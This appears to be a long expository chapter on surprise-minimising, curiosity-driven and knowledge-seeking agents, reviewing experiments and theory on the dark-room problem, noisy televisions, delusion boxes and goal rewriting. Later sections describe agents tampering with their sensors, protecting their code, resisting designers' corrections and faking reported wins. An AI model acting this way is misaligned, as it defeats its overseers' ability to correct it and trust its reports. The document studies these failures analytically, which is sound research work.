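### The comfortable room and the pessimist

Sun and Firestone test the appeal to optimism by imagining a dark room with a drip that keeps the body's fluids and salts in balance, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. This "Homeostatic Room" fulfils every prediction about glucose, water and temperature, so it should be ideal for an agent whose optimism concerns only its body. They think most people would still leave.

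A defender of the theory can say that people also predict friends, walks and feasts, but an ascetic may be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone argue that we can tell which predictions are optimistic only by knowing what the person wants, so the theory still depends on the desires it was supposed to replace. They add that we can't identify those desires by appealing to evolution, because people such as the ascetic do not simply follow their evolved drives.

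Pessimistic predictions are a harder problem for the view that people act to fulfil their predictions. Someone going out for the evening may predict, from experience, that they will drink too much, and so take less cash or ask friends to watch over them. If the view were right, this person should instead drink too much in order to be right, and the friends should encourage it, since they now expect it too. Investors who foresee a crash would also have a reason to cause one.

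The difficulty arises when an agent uses the same probability to forecast its behaviour and to choose it. Suppose an agent that minimises surprisal forecasts a probability of 0.8 that it will drink too much. If this forecast also guides action, a sober evening has a surprisal of 1.61 and a drunken one 0.22, so the agent drinks. Now suppose the agent has a separate preference that gives drinking too much a probability of 0.05. Relative to this preference, a drunken evening has a surprisal of 3.00 and a sober one 0.05. If asking friends for help lowers the forecast from 0.8 to 0.3, the average surprisal under the preference falls from 2.41 to 0.93, so the agent asks.

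Under the first version, an animal that had learned to expect pain on nine days out of ten would find a painless day surprising, at 2.30 nats, and so would have a reason to hurt itself. The theory would then predict pain-seeking in the animals with the worst lives. How such an animal would behave as its expectations shift is a question about learning, but the mechanism alone makes this version hard to believe as a general account of animals.

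Van de Cruys and colleagues could answer that the drinker's forecast lacks the kind of precision that moves the body. That would prevent the disaster, but the assignment of precision would then distinguish what the drinker wants from what the drinker merely expects. The formal versions of active inference make this distinction explicit by using one distribution for what the agent forecasts under each plan and another for what it prefers. Pessimism is not a problem for these versions, but it is for the stronger claim by Van de Cruys and colleagues that there is no essential difference between goals and predictions.

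### Where the preferences come from

In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) divides the objection into three problems. The first is why agents don't avoid stimulation altogether, which Sims thinks can be solved by appealing to the agent's model. The second is why agents seek states that are improbable but valuable. Sims takes examples from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who asked whether a person who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be surprising, and whether a wolf that suddenly finds plenty of deer should eat only its usual amount. The third problem is whether the theory avoids such results only by becoming trivial.

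One could answer that the lottery winner has a deeper expectation of being fed and secure, which the ticket fulfils. Sims then asks how such expectations survive. If the brain learned them from the world, a lifetime of poverty should have changed them. If they are innate but the brain stores them like any other belief, it is unclear why they do not change when they turn out to be false. Sims suggests that they may be fixed in the body's chemistry and structure, and that natural selection put them there.

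The daily clock of cyanobacteria shows how a body could do this without a brain. These bacteria photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night, because the two processes interfere with each other chemically. They keep to a cycle of about 24 hours even without light. If light arrives when the clock is set for night, the resulting photosynthesis raises the level of phosphate, which alters a protein in the clock and resets it. Sims adopts a reading in which the rhythm is a built-in expectation and the phosphate is an error signal.

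This explains how an expectation can resist most evidence while still responding to some. It also means that selection determines what the expectation is. A bacterium with a clock set to the wrong hours would also have an expectation and would correct errors relative to it. Sims accepts that the broadest form of the theory may be an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, which is literally false but useful for framing more specific hypotheses.

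A separate objection is that predictive processing may be too slow. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, a response to Sun and Firestone that was not published as a letter, imagines opening the front door to find an elephant in the living room. In predictive processing, the higher levels of the brain receive only the difference between what they predicted and what arrived. If that difference carries little information, the brain needs many rounds of guessing, like a parent who offers a toddler one food after another and hears only "no". If it carries enough to identify the elephant, the brain could have sent the original information instead. An animal facing a lion doesn't have time for many rounds. Klein accepts that the trade-off sometimes favours prediction, as in the control of movement, so the objection concerns how much of the brain works this way, not which goals are possible.

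### Agents rewarded for low surprise

Computer scientists have built agents like those on the first side of Thornton's dilemma. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method in which an agent begins each episode of a game without any preferred states. The agent records the states it passes through, fits a simple probability distribution to them, and is rewarded with the logarithm of the probability the distribution gives to the next state. It then adds that state to the record and repeats the process. Familiar states therefore bring more reward than unfamiliar ones.

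In Tetris, for example, the model keeps a separate probability for each square of the board. If a square has been full in 5 of the last 100 states, finding it empty adds −0.05 to the reward and finding it full adds −3.00. The agent also receives the current probabilities as input, so it can learn to accept an unfamiliar state now to make later ones more predictable.

The method works well where disruptions occur without the agent causing them. Berseth and colleagues tested it on agents that received no reward for surviving. On a small Tetris board, pieces pile up in new patterns unless the player clears them. After 3,000 epochs of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly, with no losses, and matched an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. The estimated entropy of its states was 5.2, compared with 17.1 for random play. In two scenarios based on the game Doom, agents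 learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

An appendix reports a less encouraging result. In the Doom scenarios, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible because this returned them to a similar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could keep its surprise low by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower until it lost. The researchers changed the game so that a loss emptied the board but the episode continued, which forced the agent to learn to clear rows.

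In these cases, minimising surprise led the agent to end its game early. The sign of the reward may also have contributed in Tetris. The reward was the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so no further step could raise the total. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent with only negative rewards will choose certain death when it can. Losing a game differs from dying because another game follows, but the claim that agents who avoid surprise last longer was false for these agents until the designers removed the option of ending the game quickly.

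Another experiment is relevant to the appeal to the long run. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room through doors whose positions changed in every episode. Looking for the room meant more surprise at first but much less later, so it was the better plan by the agent's own standard, as Seth and colleagues would expect. But the agent did not explore enough to find the room until Berseth and colleagues added a separate curiosity bonus for visiting new places.

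### What the agents do in quiet places

Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do little in static environments, and later experiments confirmed this. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) placed a surprise-minimising agent in four rooms, some empty and others full of flashing lights or other random changes. The agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found that the same kind of agent stood still in an unchanging maze. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, it caught them, because a caught butterfly no longer changes the scene.

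Two experiments with Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, gave conflicting results. Fickinger and colleagues report that the surprise-minimiser did better there than in any other game they tried, because avoiding surprise largely meant avoiding cars. The surprise-minimiser scored zero in the experiment by Hugessen and colleagues. The two teams used different learning algorithms, and neither result explains the other. At the least, the goal "minimise surprise" isn't enough on its own to predict whether an agent will cross the road.

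Both teams got more varied behaviour by adding a second objective. Fickinger and colleagues had two policies take turns controlling one body, with one trying to surprise the other. The policy that avoided surprise first learned to retreat to a dark room, then learned to lock the door after its opponent learned to go back to the flashing lights. Hugessen and colleagues let an agent choose at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise, based on which gave it more influence over the entropy of its surroundings. This agent solved the maze, played Tetris well and caught more than half of the butterflies in the large field.

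These experiments support Thornton's claim about agents without substantive expectations. Such agents tend to stay in a quiet place when one is available. The experiments do not test Friston's reply, because his agents start with expectations about food, light and temperature. The agents in the maze and the rooms also had no bodies to maintain, so staying still could not starve them.

### Preferences in the place of a goal

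Friston's reply shows that the objection does not refute active inference, because an agent with suitable preferences will leave the dark room. If it also values information, it will leave some bright rooms too. The objection does refute the idea that avoiding unpredictable sensations is enough by itself to explain animal behavior. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), however, treats it as uncertain whether evolution explains why people leave dark rooms, and warns that a similar problem arises if we define an AI agent's intelligence by how much internal reward it collects.

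The replies all add something to the bare instruction to avoid surprise. Friston adds a model that expects light, and Van de Cruys and colleagues add a precise prediction of a full stomach. These additions determine where the agent goes, so they function as goals. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on agency in AI systems, treats this as a strength, because the theory keeps a place for desires as well as beliefs. It attributes an agent's odd behaviour to unusual preferences, mistaken beliefs or wrong assumptions in its model, rather than to a fault in how the agent makes decisions.

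Berseth and colleagues demonstrated this with their Tetris agent. They kept the same reward rule but gave the agent a goal by filling its record, which had previously started empty, with pictures of a board they wanted to see. The agent then placed its pieces to imitate the picture, a box in one case and a checkerboard in the other.

If preferences explain why agents avoid the dark room, some agent could also want to be there for its own sake. An animal with that goal would die of thirst within days in an ordinary cellar, but it could stay in Sun and Firestone's furnished room, with the lights off, for as long as the drip and the thermostat kept working.

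## What happens to agents built to seek surprise

Researchers have also designed agents that do the opposite of the surprise-minimisers and seek out what they can't predict. How these agents behave depends a lot on how the designer measures surprise. Some stop exploring and stare at noise, some run out of things to learn, and some learn to avoid dying although nobody rewards them for surviving.

### Three rewards for surprise

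The simplest measure of surprise is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation from its current observation and action, and its reward grows with the model's error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as the surprisal of the next observation under this model. In practice, they use the squared difference between the prediction and the actual observation.

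An entropy-seeking agent considers many hypotheses about its world and weights each by how probable it seems. It combines their predictions into a single probability ξ(e) for each possible percept e, and its reward for observing e is −ln ξ(e). The average reward is the entropy of the next percept, so the agent chooses the actions whose results it is least sure of.

An information-seeking agent has the same hypotheses, but its reward is the information gain about which of them is true. Aslanides (2016) calculates this in *AIXIJS* as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. A percept can leave the agent less certain, which gives a negative reward, but the expected reward is never negative.

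A weakness of the first two rewards is that an agent can keep earning them by watching something random, however much it learns. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model can't predict a random event, so its expected prediction error is the entropy of the event.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an agent can toss a coin as often as it likes, and at first considers every possible bias equally likely. The first toss has a surprisal of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whichever way the coin lands. If the agent knew the bias, the surprisal would average 0.50 nats over all the possible biases. The difference, 0.19 nats, is how much information the agent expects the first toss to give about the bias.

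If the coin is in fact fair, its tosses stay just as hard to predict, but they say less and less about the bias:

| Tosses so far, half of them heads | Expected surprisal of the next toss | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |

After n tosses, the expected information gain from the next toss is roughly 1/(2n). An agent that seeks prediction error, like one that seeks entropy, keeps getting reward from the coin. If it records heads as 1 and tails as 0 and predicts 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 on every toss.

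The information-seeker soon has a reason to do something else. If another activity always offers 0.01 nats a step, it does better to leave the coin after about 50 tosses. If it has a second coin of unknown bias, it will switch after a single toss, because another toss of the first coin is worth only 0.14 nats and a toss of the new one is worth 0.19. The entropy-seeker has no such reason to leave a fair coin, though it would leave a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten, which yields only 0.33 nats a toss.

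Neither agent's goal changes as it learns, but the information-seeker gradually runs out of things to learn. Suppose both agents have a discount factor of 0.99 and can observe only the coin. After 1,000 tosses, the entropy-seeker still expects a discounted total of 69 nats from the rest of its life, while the information-seeker expects about 0.05, so the entropy-seeker has much more to lose by dying, by its own standard.

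The agent's initial beliefs determine whether the information ever runs out completely. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain. If the coin could have only eight possible biases, all equally likely, the agent could never expect to gain more than ln 8, or 2.08 nats. With a continuous range of biases there is no limit, but the expected total grows slowly, reaching about 3.0 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.5 after a million.

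### Theorems about knowledge-seekers

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It resembles AIXI but needs no teacher to define rewards. An ordinary learner has to choose between using what it knows and looking for something better, but Orseau told Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that a knowledge-seeker doesn't face this choice, because for it "exploration is exploitation".

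The first knowledge-seeking agents were entropy-seekers. Orseau proved that they eventually behave optimally by their own standard in deterministic worlds, where the same history and action always lead to the same percept. There, the agent is uncertain only about which world it is in, so entropy equals information gain, as it did for the unlabelled parcel.

In a random world, the entropy-seeker treats noise as information. Orseau told Muehlhauser that this 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced it with an information-seeker and proved that the new agent doesn't make this mistake and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Orseau expected it to stay with one source of information for a while, explore elsewhere and later come back,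 much like the agent with two coins.

Even this agent can't settle every question. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then could count against it, and there is always a similar hypothesis with a later date.

Both kinds of agent are idealisations that no computer could run exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a computer can in principle approach near-optimal versions of both if the agents have a finite lifetime. The computer would keep revising its choice of action until it settled on a nearly optimal one, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

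### Hooked on noise

Aslanides built small versions of these agents and put them in mazes on a grid of 100 squares. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", a square beside the starting point produced a random percept at every step from a large set of equally likely ones. The entropy-seekers stopped exploring and watched it constantly, while the information-seeker ignored it and explored the maze normally.

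The noise yields more surprise when it is drawn from a larger set of percepts. If there are 1,000 equally likely percepts, watching the noise yields ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at each step. A square that is equally likely to be empty or to contain something yields at most 0.69 nats, and only until the agent has found out which. No ordinary discovery in the maze could yield as much surprise as the noise.

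A separate experiment used a dispenser that paid out a reward three times out of four, with no special source of noise. The dispenser's rewards didn't count towards the knowledge-seekers' goals. Aslanides tested the information-seeker and two entropy-seekers, one with the reward −ln ξ(e) and the other with −ξ(e), which also favours improbable percepts. Each agent had 200 steps, and Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs. In one condition, the agents knew the maze and that it had exactly one dispenser. In the other, they formed a separate belief about each square, so finding a dispenser in one square didn't change their beliefs about the rest.

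| Agent | Share of maze explored, one known dispenser | Share of maze explored, separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeker | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Entropy-seeker, −ξ(e) | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Entropy-seeker, −ln ξ(e) | 65.9% | 72.7% |

When the agents knew there was only one dispenser, finding it removed their last uncertainty about the maze. The entropy-seekers then stayed on it, because its irregular rewards were the only thing they still could not predict. This made them better at collecting the reward than an agent whose goal was to collect it, a result that Aslanides could not explain.

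Once the information-seeker had nothing more to learn, every action was worth zero, so it began to wander at random. The agent and its goal were both intact, but it could no longer pursue the goal, which fits the definition of a self-undermining goal. The agent in the other condition still had squares to investigate, so the problem comes from combining this goal with a world simple enough to learn completely.

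Nothing in the maze could kill an agent, but the result suggests that an agent that had learned everything would be indifferent to death, because living and dying would both be worth zero to it. The homeostatic agent with the reversed reward is in the same position once it has moved as far from health as it can. If an agent that had learned everything chose at random among its five actions, and one of them were always fatal, it would survive for five steps on average.

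### Curiosity in games and robots

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published early versions of artificial curiosity in 1991. One rewarded an agent for its model's prediction errors, and another rewarded it for improvements in the model. The second kind of reward, known as learning progress, works much like information gain in the case of the coin. Suppose the model's average surprisal falls from 0.80 to 0.70 nats over the first hundred tosses, which earns the agent a reward of 0.10. The average surprisal of a fair coin can't fall below 0.69, so the agent can earn at most 0.01 more. It loses interest in both what it has mastered and what it can't learn.

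Burda and colleagues used the simpler reward, prediction error, in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Their agents never received the game score during training. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors, so the agents predicted a compressed description of the picture instead. In one version, a neural network with fixed random weights produced the description. Another version learned to describe whatever helped it work out which action had led from one picture to the next.

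The version with random descriptions outscored random play in 70 per cent of the Atari games, and the version with learned descriptions did so in 75 per cent. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works because game designers lead players onwards by showing them new things. Curiosity doesn't help when novelty has little to do with score, and the agents did worse than random play in some games, such as Ice Hockey.

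The games did not expose the weakness for noise, so Burda and colleagues tested for it in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained only on this reward never found it, but agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that switched to a random channel whenever the agent chose to change it. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the reward consistently. A description that leaves out whatever the agent can't affect might filter out an ordinary television, but this agent could change the channel.

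The coin and the television are unpredictable because they are random, but a weak learner may also never learn to predict something that isn't random. Burda and colleagues warn that this can happen when an agent's model is too simple or when the agent can't see enough of what is going on. For an agent whose model can't learn multiplication, a screen of correctly solved multiplication problems would be as rewarding as static.

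Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. A fixed, randomly initialised network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list from the same observation. The agent's bonus is the second network's error. If the agent watches coin tosses, heads always produces one list and tails another, so the second network can learn both and the coin stops being rewarding, even though nobody can predict the next toss. A television that kept showing new pictures could still earn the agent a bonus. With this bonus and the game's own rewards, an agent did better than the average human at Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard for learning agents, without seeing human demonstrations. It occasionally completed the first level.

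In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) also used information gain to train a simulated robot with wheels and an arm to obey commands such as "push red cube". The robot's model of the world learns to reduce the gap between its beliefs before and after each observation, while the part that chooses actions gets a reward for widening that gap. The robot therefore always looks for experiences that its model has not yet learned from.

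Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots on 60 of 180 possible commands and tested them on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with a curiosity reward succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the new commands, while robots without it succeeded on 41 per cent. With twice as much training, the robots without the reward reached 80.8 per cent, so curiosity mainly made learning faster in this case.

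This doesn't settle the problem of the noisy television, because the robots had no such distraction. Their reward also depends on changes in beliefs about hidden variables at each moment, whereas the coin example involved learning a fixed fact, the coin's bias. If someone keeps tossing a coin under a cup and then lifting the cup, each look gives the agent 0.69 nats of information about how the coin has landed, and this amount never declines. An agent rewarded for that kind of information could watch the cup forever. An information-seeking agent will stop seeking out noise only if its designer rewards it for learning how the world works rather than what just happened.

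### When death is dull

Burda and colleagues did not instruct their game-playing agents to survive. They even withheld the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn how to play from it. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, death is another change of scene, which the agent will avoid "only if it is boring".

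Agents built to seek surprise learned to stay alive, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys makes the remaining pattern more complicated, while losing the last life restores the familiar wall. When two of these agents played each other in Pong, their rallies grew longer until they broke the software that ran the game. The background began to change colour at random, and the game stopped responding to the players.

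The same reward could favour dying if each new life began somewhere unfamiliar. If every death sent the agent to a newly generated level, for example, it would have a reason to die as soon as its current level became predictable. So whether curiosity protects an agent depends on what the agent expects to observe after a fatal action.

An agent gets no more surprise after a real death, but the moments just before it may be full of surprises. Suppose a crash would give an agent 5 nats of surprise and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the fair coin forever is worth 69 nats, so an agent that has the coin avoids the crash. If the same agent lives somewhere so quiet that it gets only 0.01 nats a step, the rest of its life is worth 1 nat and it does better to crash. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would crash even if it had the coin, because the coin would be worth only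 1.4 nats to it. A harmless source of noise can therefore keep an entropy-seeker alive, though it also stops the agent from exploring.

The zero point of the reward also matters here. Aslanides notes that −ln ξ(e) and −ξ(e) are almost the same for probable percepts, apart from an added constant. But −ln ξ(e) is never negative, while −ξ(e) always is. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, watching the coin forever is worth 69 by the first measure and −50 by the second. Like the agents with only negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied, an agent with the second reward would therefore choose certain death over watching the coin or anything else.

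Information-seekers have a different reason to avoid death. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent that only wanted to predict its future correctly might jump into a trap where every observation was the same, because its predictions would then be perfect. The information-seeker places no value on the jump because it would learn nothing more afterwards.

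A trap is more tempting when the agent isn't sure it is one. As a child, one of Cohen's team wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. Suppose an information-seeker thinks a jump is equally likely to be harmless or fatal, and that it would learn nothing if it died. It would gain 0.69 nats if it survived, or 0.35 nats on average, but it would also have a 50 per cent chance of losing everything else it could still learn. The jump is therefore worth the risk only if the agent expects to learn less than 0.69 nats from the rest of its life. A patient information-seeker would put off its most dangerous experiments until it had little else to learn, and then carry them out.

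Some agents use curiosity as a means to reward. One of them, BayesExp, looks for information whenever it expects to gain more than a certain amount, and this threshold falls towards zero over time. According to Cohen and colleagues, BayesExp is among the agents that explore so thoroughly that they end up dead or incapacitated. Their proof is about agents that seek reward, so it doesn't show that the same must happen to an agent that seeks only information.

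Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. The more information Mentee expects to gain by exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. Over time, it performs at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less. Leaving exploration to a mentor protects the agent only if the mentor already knows which experiments are too dangerous to try.

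The game-playing agents needed no mentor, because they could die many times and keep what they had learned. An agent with only one life can't learn from its own death that dying brings little surprise, so it has to expect this from the start or infer it from other evidence.

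## Agents that can change their inputs or rewrite their goals

A noisy television can distract a curious agent only if the agent comes across one. A more capable agent could tamper with its own sensors so that they indicate success whatever happens in the world, or rewrite the goal that defines success.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied tampering by imagining a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent gives the box a program. The box runs the program on whatever arrives from the world and passes the result to the sensors. The starting program leaves the input unchanged.

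They compared four agents based on AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. All four predict and plan equally well but have different utility functions:

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, a number from 0 to 1 | Sets the number to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, which it can do only once | Produces those observations |
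| Prediction-seeking | Each observation it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Mostly ignores it |

The reward-seeker may not be certain that it has a box. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward it would then get by not using the box. Ring and Orseau make assumptions that favour ignoring the box. If there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing, and not trying earns the maximum reward of 1. Using the box is then worth at least P per step, and ignoring it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

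P > Pr + (1 − P), which gives P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once P exceeds about 0.67. If r is 0.9, P has to exceed about 0.91, because the agent has less to gain. These thresholds are upper limits. If r were 0.5 and a world without a box also gave a reward of only 0.5 per step, the agent would use the box once P exceeded 0.5.

The goal-seeker needs much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step it takes to succeed. Suppose three observations are enough to show success, but actually reaching the goal takes at least ten actions. Faking success then has a utility of at least P/2³, and real success has a utility of at most 1/2¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if P is above 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent.

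The prediction-seeker uses the box because the real world is complicated. The number of errors it makes while learning about a world is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability it first gave that world. Suppose it gave its actual world a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and all worlds with a delusion box a combined probability of 1 in 2²⁰. It would make about 1,000 errors while learning everything about its world, but only about 20 while learning that it has a box. After that, it can show itself the same picture forever and never make another error.

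The knowledge-seeker has no such reason to use the box. It already knows the program it gave the box, so it can't learn anything more about the outside world from the output. But this is true only if the agent chose every program the box runs. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker is an early entropy-seeker, like the one Orseau thought might stare at a detuned television forever, so if the box contained a source of random numbers, the agent might watch that instead.

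The reward-seeker stops doing what its designers wanted, but its goal doesn't undermine itself, because the agent keeps the same final goal and achieves it perfectly. It can also keep observing the rest of the world, since it needs to change only one number. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace all their observations, so they can't see any danger outside the box.

### Wanting the world instead of the reading

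Behaviour like the reward-seeker's is called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward, from other kinds of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a measure that works as designed but captures the designer's intention badly.

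In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies to Ring and Orseau that an agent can avoid the delusion box if its utility depends on its model of the world instead of its raw observations. Suppose an agent wants a vault to contain diamonds. It can predict that the box would show it diamonds while the vault stayed empty, so using the box would gain it nothing. Hibbard says he avoids methamphetamine for a similar reason: he predicts from his model of the world that the drug would stop him from valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now. He accepts that this protection requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one has more basic problems, such as the risk of shooting itself with a pistol it mistakes for a hair dryer.

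Whether a harmful goal destroys its holder can depend on whether the goal refers to sensor readings or to the agent's model of the world. A robot that wants a high reading on its damage sensor can use a delusion box to fake the reading and stay unharmed. If it instead wants real damage, as represented in its model of the world, the box doesn't help and it has to injure itself. Hibbard's remedy of defining goals in terms of the model therefore makes the robot pursue its goal more faithfully, but also puts it in more danger.

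Conflicting preferences might also offer some protection, because a trick that satisfies one preference may fail to satisfy another. In active inference, preferences concern the agent's own observations, so a fake observation can satisfy them. Suppose a man wants his bathroom scales to show a lower weight. He could adjust the scales, but if he also wants his brother to find him fitter, that won't be enough, and he may end up exercising. However, an agent that acts sometimes on one preference and sometimes on another is less consistent. A delusion box that controlled everything the man saw could also fake both the scales and his brother's approval. People may also resist such tricks for Hibbard's simpler reason, which is that they want to be fit and not just to see evidence of it.

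A shortcut may cause an agent to fail even when the agent's best plan barely uses it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a simulated maze where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents received a homeostatic reward, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, for reducing three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents also had a shortcut, an action that reset all three needs to zero.

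Gains and losses in drive cancel as before, so an agent could never get more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode, however often it pressed the reset. Finishing quickly earned almost 1 more. The best plan Metoyer found was therefore to press the reset once or twice and still finish. But agents with the reset learned to finish in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second maze, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20.

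The agents with the reset kept choosing almost at random and missed most of the reward available to them, so they hadn't found a clever way to satisfy their goal. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from their reward for each press, they learned to finish in every run. Finishing had been the better choice even without this penalty, so the fault was in how they learned, not in their rewards.

### When the agent's code is part of the world

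The agents in the first part of Ring and Orseau's paper can't die, so they lose nothing by using a delusion box. The second part places the agent's code inside the world, where both the agent and its surroundings can change it. A change that stops the code from pursuing the agent's utility function is equivalent to death.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a world in which the only program that can replace the agent is a "simpleton", which always sets the box to show a reward of 0. An intact reward-seeker always sets the box to show 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the reward-seeker's code is intact, so the reward-seeker and the survival agent have the same utility in every situation and make the same choices.

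Whatever the designers meant the reward to encourage, the reward-seeking agent now cares only about protecting its code. Ring and Orseau expect something similar under reasonable conditions in the real world. They support their claims with arguments, and with proofs where they can, but don't present them as theorems. The argument here depends on what the replacement program would do. If that program also set the box to show 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced. It protects its code only because it expects any other code to run the box less well.

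The other agents can't stay in the box so easily. The prediction-seeker makes no errors while the box shows it a predictable sequence, but it can't see threats to its code. To detect them, it has to observe the real world, where it will make errors. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might also pursue its goal in the real world if that isn't too dangerous. The knowledge-seeker needs intact code to keep learning, but intact code alone gives it no utility, so it can't become a pure survival agent.

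Even an agent whose only final goal is to survive may fail to learn something it needs to know. Suppose one of its actions causes the world to delete its code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent is confident enough that this will keep happening, it never tries the action again. If the action later became harmless, or the only escape from a greater danger, the agent wouldn't find out. AIXI has the same problem with the cliff it never jumps off.

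### Present or future utility

Using a delusion box leaves an agent's goal unchanged. Whether an agent will rewrite its goal depends on how it evaluates a future in which it has a different one. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

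They compare three ways to evaluate this command. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present function but assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now, even if it changes its own code. A realistic agent also uses its present function but correctly predicts how the rewritten agent would play.

Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing properly and would earn 0.1 if it stopped caring about the game. With γ = 0.9, the three agents calculate these values:

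| Agent | Utility function it uses | Future play it predicts after the command | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | As good as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Careless | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that always making this kind of change is optimal for such an agent (Theorem 14). Afterwards, the agent might not care whether anyone switches it off, or it might work only to survive so that it can keep receiving its utility of 1.

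The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its goal, because it expects no change in its behaviour (Theorem 15). It may therefore rewrite its goal or damage its own computer by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock. The realistic agent never makes a change that would leave its later choices worse by its original utility function (Theorem 16). It might make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. The theorem covers changes to the agent's goal but not to its inputs, so the agent might also alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

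These proofs hold whether the original utility function rewards chess, paperclips or injury. A hedonistic agent has the same reason to give up its goal whether it wants to be injured or to win at chess, and a realistic agent has the same reason to keep its goal in either case. But the theorems assume that changes to an agent's code don't directly affect its utility or what it observes. They therefore don't cover an agent that wants to damage its own program, or one that other agents treat differently because of its goals.

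Realistic agents have drawbacks too. If designers make a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove any random exploration they add to its behaviour, because exploring usually lowers the utility it expects. Some agents could therefore protect their goal but lose the chance to discover how best to achieve it.

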